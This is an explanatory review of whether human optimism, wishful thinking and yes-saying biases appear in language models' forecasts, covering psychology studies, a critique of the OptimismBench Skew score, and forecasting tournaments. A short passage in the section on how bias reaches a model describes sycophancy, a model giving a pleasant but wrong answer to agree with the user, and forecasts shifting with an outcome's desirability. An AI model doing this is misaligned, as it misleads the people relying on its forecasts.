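# Whether Human Emotional Biases Carry Over into AI Judgements about the Future

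## What is an emotional bias in a forecast?

An emotional bias in a forecast is an error that varies with how welcome an outcome would be or with the forecaster's mood. Psychologists have looked for such errors in people since the 1930s, when they noticed that voters of every party tend to expect their own candidate to win. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their answers. People now ask these models what will happen in elections, in markets and in their own lives. If hope or fear biases human forecasts, the models could learn that bias.

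### One forecast, four explanations

A football fan's prediction that her team will win can be emotionally biased. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed 386 fans of American professional football through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Each week the fans picked the winner of every game, and they earned more for accurate picks. They picked their favourite team 69 per cent of the time, but those teams won 50 per cent of their games. The fans' optimism was as strong after four months of results as after four weeks.

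The obvious explanation is that the fans expected to win because they wanted to. Mood could also play a part. A fan who is cheerful for some unrelated reason may think well of her team's chances, and *Optimism bias*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, lists a good mood among the causes of unrealistic optimism. (Fear tends to raise people's estimates of risk, and anger tends to lower them.) Or she may lack information. If she reads about her own team all week and knows little about the opponent, she has more reasons to expect a win than a loss, regardless of what she wants. Finally, she may have a habit of agreeing with the question, called *yes-saying* here. "Will your team win?" names one outcome, and some people give too high a probability to whatever outcome a question names, good or bad. If asked for the chance that her team will lose, a fan with this habit would overestimate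 that too.

Massey and colleagues could rule out some of this because they had the bookmakers' odds and the teams' records, and had asked the fans how much they knew about each team and how much of its games they had watched. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and the gap was still about 16 points after the researchers adjusted for all these factors. Half of the fans also rated each week how badly they wanted the win, and those who wanted it more predicted it more often. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that desire influenced the predictions, because the fans gave the ratings after predicting, and their predictions may have partly influenced their ratings.

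### The terms

A *lean* is an average error in one direction. One bad forecast cannot show it, since a team with a 70 per cent chance still loses three times in ten. It takes many questions. If a forecaster gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ events, and $o_i$ is 1 when event $i$ happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i).$$

The number is most useful when calculated separately for good and bad outcomes. *Valence* is whether an outcome, a word or an emotion is positive or negative. Someone who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or underestimates the chance of bad ones, has an *optimism bias*, whatever the cause. Someone who overestimates the chance of both good and bad outcomes is probably yes-saying.

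*Wishful thinking* is a narrower idea because it includes a cause. It means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) stress this distinction in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. A person may underrate her risk of a disease because she never learned what causes it, and a roulette player may bet on a number because of a mistaken theory about streaks. Both are too optimistic, but neither case shows that desire caused the optimism. A match between hopes and expectations does not show this either. In the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. But what voters know about a candidate can shape both their preference and their prediction, and some people come to support a candidate because they expect him to win.

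*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion that one prefers for reasons other than its truth. Wishful thinking is one form of it. A pundit who defends a gloomy prediction because she has already published it is also engaged in motivated reasoning, even if she dreads the outcome.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, measured calibration on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the price serves as the crowd's probability. In 6,150 markets where people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, the final prices averaged 49.4 per cent, but 45.0 per cent of the outcomes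 happened. For events outside anyone's own life, the gap was under one percentage point.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases, such as the share of thesis drafts that meet their deadline. On the first day of trading, Manifold's users pushed the prices of outside events down towards the base rate, but they hardly moved the prices of other people's goals. The overpricing disappeared when a question was about something the person would not want, such as a relapse. A general tendency to favour "yes" would have inflated those prices too, so desire seems to be part of the explanation. But traders who knew the person did not make larger errors, although we would expect them to if they were rooting for that person. Chen and colleagues give more weight to missing information, because often only the person knows how their draft is going.

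### The human evidence

The classic demonstration of optimism comes from *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Weinstein, 1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. They rated their chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Although any single student could be right, the reasoning was that the whole group could not be, because everyone's risks must average out to the average risk.

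By 2011, optimism bias was one of the best-known findings in psychology. Sharot's *The optimism bias* (2011) reported that people underestimate their chances of divorce, car accidents and cancer, and expect to live longer than objective measures warrant. *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) reported that 79 per cent of participants revised their risk estimates more after good news than after bad, though other researchers dispute this result.

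None of this isolates the effect of wishing, which requires changing how desirable an outcome is while keeping its probability the same. Francis Irwin did this with packs of cards in a 1953 experiment that Krizan and Windschitl recount. Students knew what share of each pack was marked, from 10 to 90 per cent. Drawing a marked card from one pack won a point, and drawing one from an otherwise identical pack lost a point. Before each draw, the students said whether they expected a marked card. They said yes 61 per cent of the time when it would win them a point and 48 per cent of the time when it would lose them one. Since the odds were the same, the stake must account for the difference.

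People cannot simply decide what to believe, but their wishes can still influence their judgements. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed an explanation that most later work builds on. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, a student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than past failures, and may work out a theory of why her kind of personality succeeds. But she also needs a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if she cannot build one, she gives up the conclusion. On this account, desire influences judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous.

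Kunda was responding to critics who had pointed out in the 1970s that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could also be explained without motives. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem plausible given what they already believe. The same objection will apply more strongly to a machine.

### The dispute over wishful thinking

Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was. They found far less wishful thinking than its reputation suggests.

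| Setting | What people gave | Samples | Participants | Effect of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | A probability or confidence rating | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 |
| Contests and other realistic events | A probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 |

The odds ratio means that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. The statistic g is a difference measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small. So desire clearly affected people's predictions about cards, had no measurable effect on the probabilities they stated for the same kind of game, and had a small and inconsistent effect on probabilities for contests.

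A wish can change a yes-or-no prediction without changing the person's probability estimate. If half the cards in a pack are marked, everyone knows that the probability of drawing a marked one is 50 per cent. Someone asked for the probability can give that number, but someone asked for a yes or no has no good reason to choose either, so a wish can decide the answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, ran five experiments that support this account, which they call biased guessing. This matters for research on AI because the fans in the football study gave yes-or-no picks, whereas researchers often ask language models for percentages.

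*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) had raised similar doubts with seven experiments. In four of them, people estimated the chance of drawing a given colour from a grid or a jar of beads, and their estimates were no higher when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two others, people read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting over custody or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one side more appealing did not make readers think it more likely to win, but a cash prize tied to one side's victory had a slight effect. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance of a large weekly move in the Dow Jones share index, and a prize for one result or the other made no difference. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded, broadly in line with Kunda's account, that desire, if it has any effect, influences which evidence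 comes to mind but not the probability people infer from that evidence.

Massey and colleagues fairly reply that a five-dollar prize in a laboratory creates only a weak desire, while fans care about their teams for years. But researchers cannot randomly assign strong desires like these, so field studies of them have weaker controls than the laboratory experiments.

Weinstein's comparisons face a different objection, and a more surprising one. Harris and Hahn (2011), in an article also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same results. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give a worked example. Suppose that 6 per cent of people will get lung cancer and that everyone knows their own future perfectly. Researchers ask them to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale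 from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 per cent who will fall ill circle +3. The other 94 per cent are below the average risk, and they modestly circle −1. The group's average is

$$0.06 \times 3 + 0.94 \times (-1) = -0.76.$$

A researcher would read this as optimism, though every answer is correct. To balance the answers of the many lucky people, the few unlucky ones would have to give answers more than fifteen times as far from zero, and the scale doesn't go that far.

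The argument can be tested with rare *good* events. The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about these, because most people will correctly rate their own chances as below average. Real optimism would raise their ratings. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the artefact and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people even rated severe outcomes as more likely than neutral ones.

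In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd, Klein, Weinstein and colleagues (2013) replied that the original critique mainly concerns studies in which a group compares itself with the average person. They are right that it doesn't undermine other kinds of study. The football fans' predictions, for instance, can be checked against results.

This makes it harder to show that a model has *inherited* a human bias. Researchers would need evidence that people's forecasts of the same kind are biased, evidence that the model's are biased in the same direction, and some reason to think that the human bias caused the model's. The evidence of human bias is reasonably strong for devoted fans picking winners. It is weak for stated probabilities in general, and weaker still for lists of life events, where researchers have tended to choose common good events and rare bad ones. Weinstein's good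 events included owning a home and living past eighty. A model that rates those as more likely than a serious illness in middle age may be right about how common they are.

### How a slant could reach a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a vast collection of text, most of it written by people, and at each point produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After many repetitions, the result is a *base model*, which continues text in the way its sources would. The text includes fans' predictions, sales pitches and prophecies of doom, and a model that imitates them closely will reproduce their errors. But it also includes match reports, betting odds and actuarial tables, so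 a slant in human opinion may not carry over to the model. A slant that does carry over could be pessimistic, since much of the news is about things that went wrong.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, or *chat model*. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and train it to give the preferred kind more often. If the judges like encouragement, the model's forecasts may become more encouraging even where the original text was neutral. If the judges prefer caution, the model may exaggerate its warnings. Developers can also reward correct answers, which should reduce both effects.

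A slant from post-training may have little to do with the outcome itself. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy, in which a model gives a pleasant but wrong answer because it agrees with the user's opinion, from cases where a model gives an outcome a higher probability because it is desirable for the character the model is playing. Both could produce the same forecast, so the difference shows only when the user's opinion and the character's interests favor opposite forecasts.

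### A pattern without a feeling

A model can reproduce the pattern of an emotional bias without feeling anything. A spreadsheet that averaged the picks of the 386 football fans would favour their teams by the same 19 points, even though it has no feelings about the result. Yongsatianchot and Marsella accordingly treat wishful thinking in a model as the simulation of a human habit.

Wishful thinking in a person means believing something *because* one wants it to be true. In a model, the observable part is whether the stated probability changes when the desirability of the outcome changes and the evidence stays the same. The outcome may be desirable to the user, to a character in the prompt or to the company that built the model. A forecast that shifts in this way misleads the person relying on it, whether or not a feeling caused the shift. The shift alone would not show that the model had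 such a feeling.

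## Do language models rate good outcomes as too likely?

The main study of this question, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), tested sixteen models and labelled fourteen of them optimistic. But the score behind those labels measures a model's tendency to say yes, and an extremely optimistic model could score zero. A fairer comparison using the published data puts the models closer together and in a different order.

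### Sixty scenarios, each asked twice

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about studying, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The researchers did not state how often people in each situation succeed, and they tried to write cases where a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

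For each scenario, the researchers asked the model in separate requests for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not pass. The model replied with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. The researchers instructed it to act as an outside observer and to estimate the chance of the outcome regardless of whether it would be good or bad. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, they repeated every question five to ten times.

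The student must either pass or not pass, so the two probabilities should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama measured departures from this with a score they call Skew:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{good}) - (100 - P(\text{bad})).$$

The term in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. If the model's estimate when asked directly about success is higher than this, Skew is positive and the model counts as optimistic; if it is lower, the model counts as pessimistic. Each model's score is its average Skew over the scenarios.

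| Model | Developer | Average Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
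| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

All sixteen averages differ from zero by more than chance would explain. They also seem stable. In the models that Cho and Koshiyama rechecked, rewording the instructions did not change the sign of the score, and asking about "you" or "a close friend" instead of "a person" changed the score by less than two points. When they ran seventeen models in six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages. Scores also varied less by scenario topic than by model. The gap between models was widest for health habits, such as whether someone will keep up an exercise routine, where GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet 4.6 scored −10.2. Skew therefore measures a lasting property of each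 model, though these results don't identify that property.

Skew disappears when the odds are given or easy to calculate. Cho and Koshiyama included 15 control questions. Some needed only simple arithmetic, such as the chance that a playing card is a heart, and others gave the figure in the text, such as a graduate programme's 25 per cent acceptance rate. Every model gave the right figure, and the average Skew was zero. The models can therefore give two answers that add up to 100, but they often don't when they have to estimate the odds themselves.

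Adding one sentence of context to a scenario can change those estimates a lot. Cho and Koshiyama added, for example, that a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience, or that the founder had never worked in a startup. Favorable context raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavorable context lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet 4.6, and neither model's Skew changed sign. These changes aren't necessarily errors, because an experienced founder probably does have better prospects. To call them errors, we would need to know how much the added sentence should change the estimate.

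### Why the score does not measure optimism

The trouble with Skew is easier to see after removing the brackets:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{good}) + P(\text{bad}) - 100.$$

The score depends only on the sum of the two answers, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that rates every good outcome 80 per cent likely and every bad one 20 per cent likely gets the same score as a model that does the opposite.

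Suppose half of the students in the exam scenario pass. A model that answers 80 for passing and 20 for failing is strongly optimistic, but its Skew is 80 + 20 − 100 = 0. A model that answers 60 and 55 rates passing as only slightly more likely than failing, and it overestimates both. This is yes-saying, but its Skew is +15, which counts as optimism. In an example from Cho and Koshiyama's abstract, a model gives a startup a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism, although most readers would call those answers optimistic.

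The same thing happened with real answers in the exam scenario, where GPT-5.4 gave a 72 per cent chance of passing and a 20 per cent chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because its Skew is −8, even though the model rated success as more than three times as likely as failure.

A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let $t$ be the true probability of the good outcome, and let $e_g$ and $e_b$ be the model's errors on the two questions, so that

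$$P(\text{good}) = t + e_g, \qquad P(\text{bad}) = (100 - t) + e_b.$$

Then

$$\text{Skew} = e_g + e_b, \qquad P(\text{good}) - P(\text{bad}) = (2t - 100) + (e_g - e_b).$$

For an optimist, $e_g$ is positive and $e_b$ is negative, so the errors cancel in Skew and reinforce each other in the difference. The reverse happens for a yes-sayer, whose errors are both positive. The difference between the two answers is therefore the better measure of optimism.

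Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates response bias from moral opinion. Huang asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model that often answers yes to both questions has a response bias, and Huang's formula for that bias amounts to adding the two rates of "yes" and subtracting one. The model's opinion comes from the difference between the two rates. Huang would therefore classify what Cho and Koshiyama call optimism as response bias.

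Probability judgements can also be consistent without being accurate, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 40 per cent chance of tails is consistent but wrong. If that person hopes for heads, the error may be wishful thinking, but checking whether the answers add up to 100 per cent won't detect it.

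Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from inflating both answers rather than from directional optimism, but they still count the model among the fourteen optimists. Their comparison of base and chat models uses the same score, so inflated answers could look like optimism there too.

In a pilot study, seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action in each of ten scenarios and, separately, how strongly they would recommend the alternative. All seven had positive scores for probabilities, but six had negative scores for recommendations, ranging from −13 to −70. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution about acting. But the score again adds the two ratings together, so Llama 3.3's −69.6 means that its ratings averaged about 15 out of 100 and it recommended neither option strongly. In one scenario, a city council could approve a bike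 lane proposal as it stands or put it aside for further study. A model could reasonably rate both options low if it would recommend amending the proposal instead.

In the pilot, the models also rated how significant the opportunities and risks were. All seven scored between +16 and +42, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as a tendency to focus on the upside. But a decision can involve both large opportunities and large risks, so the two ratings need not add up to 100.

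### A fairer comparison

Cho and Koshiyama published separate average answers to the good and the bad questions for six of the models. These averages come from a smaller set of runs, so the scores differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Skew | P(good) − P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
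| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |

After correcting for how readily each model says yes, GPT-5.4-mini is still more optimistic than Sonnet 4.6, but the gap shrinks from about 21 points to 7. The order of the models also changes. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 were labelled "optimistic", but they rate bad outcomes as more likely than good ones by a slightly wider margin than the supposedly pessimistic Sonnet does.

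The exact ranking is uncertain, because Cho and Koshiyama give no margin of error for the difference, and their margins for Skew are two or three points either way. Elsewhere they report slightly different averages for GPT-5.4-mini, which would reduce its difference from +1.5 to +0.3. The figures do show that "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are poor labels for these six models. If yes-saying inflates both answers equally, adding half the difference to 50 gives each model's estimate of success without that inflation. Those estimates run from about 46 per cent for Gemini Pro to about 51 per cent for Gemini Flash.

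We can compare the six models with one another because they all answered the same questions, so the true probabilities, though unknown, are the same for each. But we can't tell whether any single model is too optimistic. All six overestimate success if 40 per cent of such exams, shops and exercise routines succeed, and underestimate it if 60 per cent do. Nobody can check the true rate, because the scenarios are invented. Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's estimates of bad outcomes as near-accurate, but they mean only that the average is close to 50, and there is no evidence that 50 is the right answer.

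A model that shows only a small difference between its estimates for good and bad outcomes may be hedging rather than balanced in its view of them. Zhu and Griffiths asked four older models, including GPT-4, about the probability of events such as rain in England or a rise in European unemployment, both alone and in combination with another event. The answers broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do, and Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull their estimates towards the middle of the scale. A pull towards 50 would shrink the difference but leave Skew unchanged, because it lowers the higher estimate by as much as it raises the lower one. For example, answers of 80 and 20 might become 65 and 35, which still add up to 100, but the difference between them would fall from 60 points to 30.

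These results also cannot show that the models learned any bias from people, because Cho and Koshiyama did not test the scenarios on human participants. They list that comparison as future work.

### Yes-saying depends on how you ask

If Skew measures yes-saying, fourteen of the sixteen models are yes-sayers when they state probabilities. This fits an older result from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), for which Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues put 31 forecasting-tournament questions to twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The average forecast was 57 per cent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 per cent) happened. The researchers suggest that the models may have a version of acquiescence bias, the survey researchers' term for yes-saying. The evidence is thin, though, since four more "yes" outcomes would have closed the gap.

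Studies of yes-or-no answers often find a bias towards "no" instead. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate one in every model tested. According to *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the bias is strongest when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and giving it the option to answer "I don't know" reduces the bias. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in OptimismBench, where models that didn't know the odds usually gave answers that were too high in total.

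Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree and concluded that they instead favour the word "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. Five models classified passages from legal texts, either by choosing between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or by answering yes or no to questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, replacing the neutral choice between labels with a plain yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to the second label by 31 to 203 per cent. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

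Braun's own counts cast doubt on the part about disagreeing. In the "disagree" version, "no" means that the clause *is* valid, which is the first label, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second label. A better check is to add up the "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of them for each passage, giving 3,394 "yes" answers for the 3,394 English passages. Four of the five models gave between 20 and 30 per cent more than that, so they tended to answer "yes" too often on this pair of questions. GPT-4o gave about 2 per cent fewer.

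A single model can also lean in opposite directions on different tasks. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences about likelihood, such as whether Savir might be at a party if he is probably going to be there. They measured bias by subtracting a model's accuracy when the right answer was no from its accuracy when the right answer was yes, so a model that always said yes would score +1. GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34, a clear preference for "no", and Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, a slight preference for "yes". In OptimismBench, however, GPT-5.4-mini gave totals that were too high and Sonnet gave totals that were too low.

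Huang's experiments suggest one way to reconcile these results. A model may answer "yes" because it tends to choose that word, the first option listed, or the affirmative verdict. Huang separated these tendencies by changing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, towards "no", when its extended reasoning was off, and nearly all of it came from the word and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini favoured it by 0.22.

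GPT-5.4-mini might avoid the word "yes" in a logic question and still give a high probability to whatever outcome a forecasting question names, since a percentage contains neither "yes" nor "no". This explanation fits only some of the evidence, because Haiku 4.5 had a positive Skew but showed no clear preference for the affirmative verdict in Huang's tests. Those tests were of moral judgements, which may not work like forecasts. Correcting a model's percentages based on its answers to yes-or-no questions could make them worse. It would be safer to ask for the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't, in the same format, and compare the two answers.

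### Forecasts about people

An older experiment came closer to testing optimism itself. For *The Futures Too Bright*, Liu and Kirshner (2024) had GPT-4 make forecasts about individual people and found that the forecasts were too positive. When they reworded the task so that it was no longer about people, but kept the data and conditions identical, the bias shrank. Yes-saying should affect both versions about equally, so it does not easily explain the change. Their other experiments suggested that part of the bias came from GPT-4's tendency to build a positive story out of qualitative information.

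Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so this result is mainly of historical interest. It resembles the overpricing of personal goals on Manifold. Chen and colleagues favoured missing information as the explanation there, but that cannot explain a difference between two versions of a task with the same data. GPT-4 may have learned to write encouragingly about people, either from human text or in post-training, and this tone may have made its forecasts more optimistic. The experiment didn't test where the habit came from.

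*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) proposes another way to separate optimism from yes-saying. The model estimates how likely an abstract person is to face a good or bad situation, then how likely the model itself is to face the same situation. Yes-saying should largely cancel out because both questions name the same event. But psychologists developed this method to compare people with their peers, and it doesn't transfer well to language models. A model cannot catch a disease or lose its savings, so a low estimate of its own risk may be correct.

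Some of the optimism may come from users. In a conference poster, Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that people are positively biased about their personal futures and that three language models matched the emotional tone of their prompts. Tai and colleagues warn that such exchanges could reinforce unrealistic optimism. But a model can match the tone of a hopeful prompt without giving a good outcome a higher probability.

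## Do their forecasts of real events err in a hopeful or fearful direction?

Language models now forecast real events about as accurately as professional forecasters, but tournaments and benchmarks mostly report the size of errors, not their direction. Studies that examine direction suggest that models overestimate the chance of whatever event a question names. The clearest evidence of optimism comes from GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns, but those turned pessimistic when researchers presented past performance as a price chart.

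An election or a month of trading has a result, unlike Cho and Koshiyama's invented scenarios. With enough results, we can check whether a model's forecasts were too optimistic.

### Accurate forecasts can still lean

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

As before, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a 90 per cent forecast of rain, which scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

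The lean defined earlier, which forecasting researchers call the *mean signed error*, keeps the sign that squaring the errors removes. Suppose four people forecast the same 200 events, half of them good and half bad. In each half, 50 events belong to a group in which 80 per cent happen, and the other 50 to a group in which 20 per cent happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for good events | Forecasts for bad events | Brier score | Signed error, good | Signed error, bad |
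|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopeful | 90 and 30 | 70 and 10 | 0.17 | +10 | −10 |
| Yes-saying | 90 and 30 | 90 and 30 | 0.17 | +10 | +10 |
| Always 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The hopeful forecaster scores almost as well as the calibrated one and far better than the person who always says 50, even though that person has no lean. A lean has little effect on the Brier score because adding a constant $b$ to the forecasts of someone with no lean raises the score by only $b^2$. A lean of ten percentage points, or 0.1, adds 0.01. The hopeful forecaster's signed error across all 200 events is also zero, because the overestimates for good events cancel the underestimates for bad ones, so good and bad events need separate calculations.

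Standard measures of calibration also can't distinguish hopeful errors from fearful ones. They average the size of the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a model with an average gap of five points could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither, as Cho and Koshiyama point out.

### How good the forecasts are

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which typically combine language models with news searches, and compares the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

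Other comparisons give broadly similar results. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* sums up that benchmark's July results. Good Judgment, a company that employs elite forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus's tournaments, where people and bots forecast the same new questions.

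Accuracy also varied by type of question. In its report on the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.5 points) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on numerical ones (+3.5). The breakdown included only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus gives the differences little weight. The scores also don't show whether the bots' forecasts were too high or too low.

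Even if these tournaments showed whether forecasts erred too high or too low, the result might partly reflect the bots' instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. When a question asks whether something will change, this instruction pushes the answer towards "no" and could hide a model's tendency to say yes.

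### Errors towards the event in the question

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model with the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the human community scored 0.084. All three models overstated how likely events were. Events they gave a chance of about 50 per cent usually happened less than half the time. The twelve older models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* had erred in the same direction.

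High forecasts could reflect a tendency to answer yes, but news coverage can also push a forecast upwards. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from early 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The news made all four models more accurate on finance questions but made three less accurate on entertainment questions.

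Two of their examples show how the news could mislead. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model correctly answered no, but it switched to yes after reading about record highs and analysts' upgrades. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June, it again correctly answered no, then switched to yes after reading headlines about a likely increase. Both errors favoured the event in the headlines, whether it was welcome, as a rising index would be to most investors, or unwelcome, as higher tariffs would be to most importers.

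### Forecasts of stock returns

Stock returns offer a better test of hope, since a higher return is good news for anyone who owns the stock. For *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) picked 50 months at random from 1926 to 2023 and ten stocks for each month, from very small companies to very large ones. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, between five and ten years of monthly returns for each stock, without naming the company. They asked it to forecast the next month's return, along with a low figure that the actual return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

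The forecasts averaged 2.0 per cent a month, while past returns in the data averaged 1.38 per cent and the stocks went on to return 1.12 per cent. The gap between the forecasts and the past average is too large to be chance, but the gap with the actual returns could be (p = 0.11), because returns in a single month vary so much. The researchers say the latter gap was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. When they asked instead for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.11 per cent. That compounds to about 62 per cent a year, which no broad group of stocks has come close to sustaining for a decade.

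GPT-4o's forecast ranges were also too narrow. The range between its low and high figures should have contained 80 per cent of the actual returns, but it contained 69 per cent. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have contained 78 per cent. Most of the misses were large gains, with 19 per cent of returns above the high figure and 11 per cent below the low one, when each should have been 10 per cent. People can do much worse. Chen, Green and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs' 80 per cent ranges contained the market's actual return only 36 per cent of the time.

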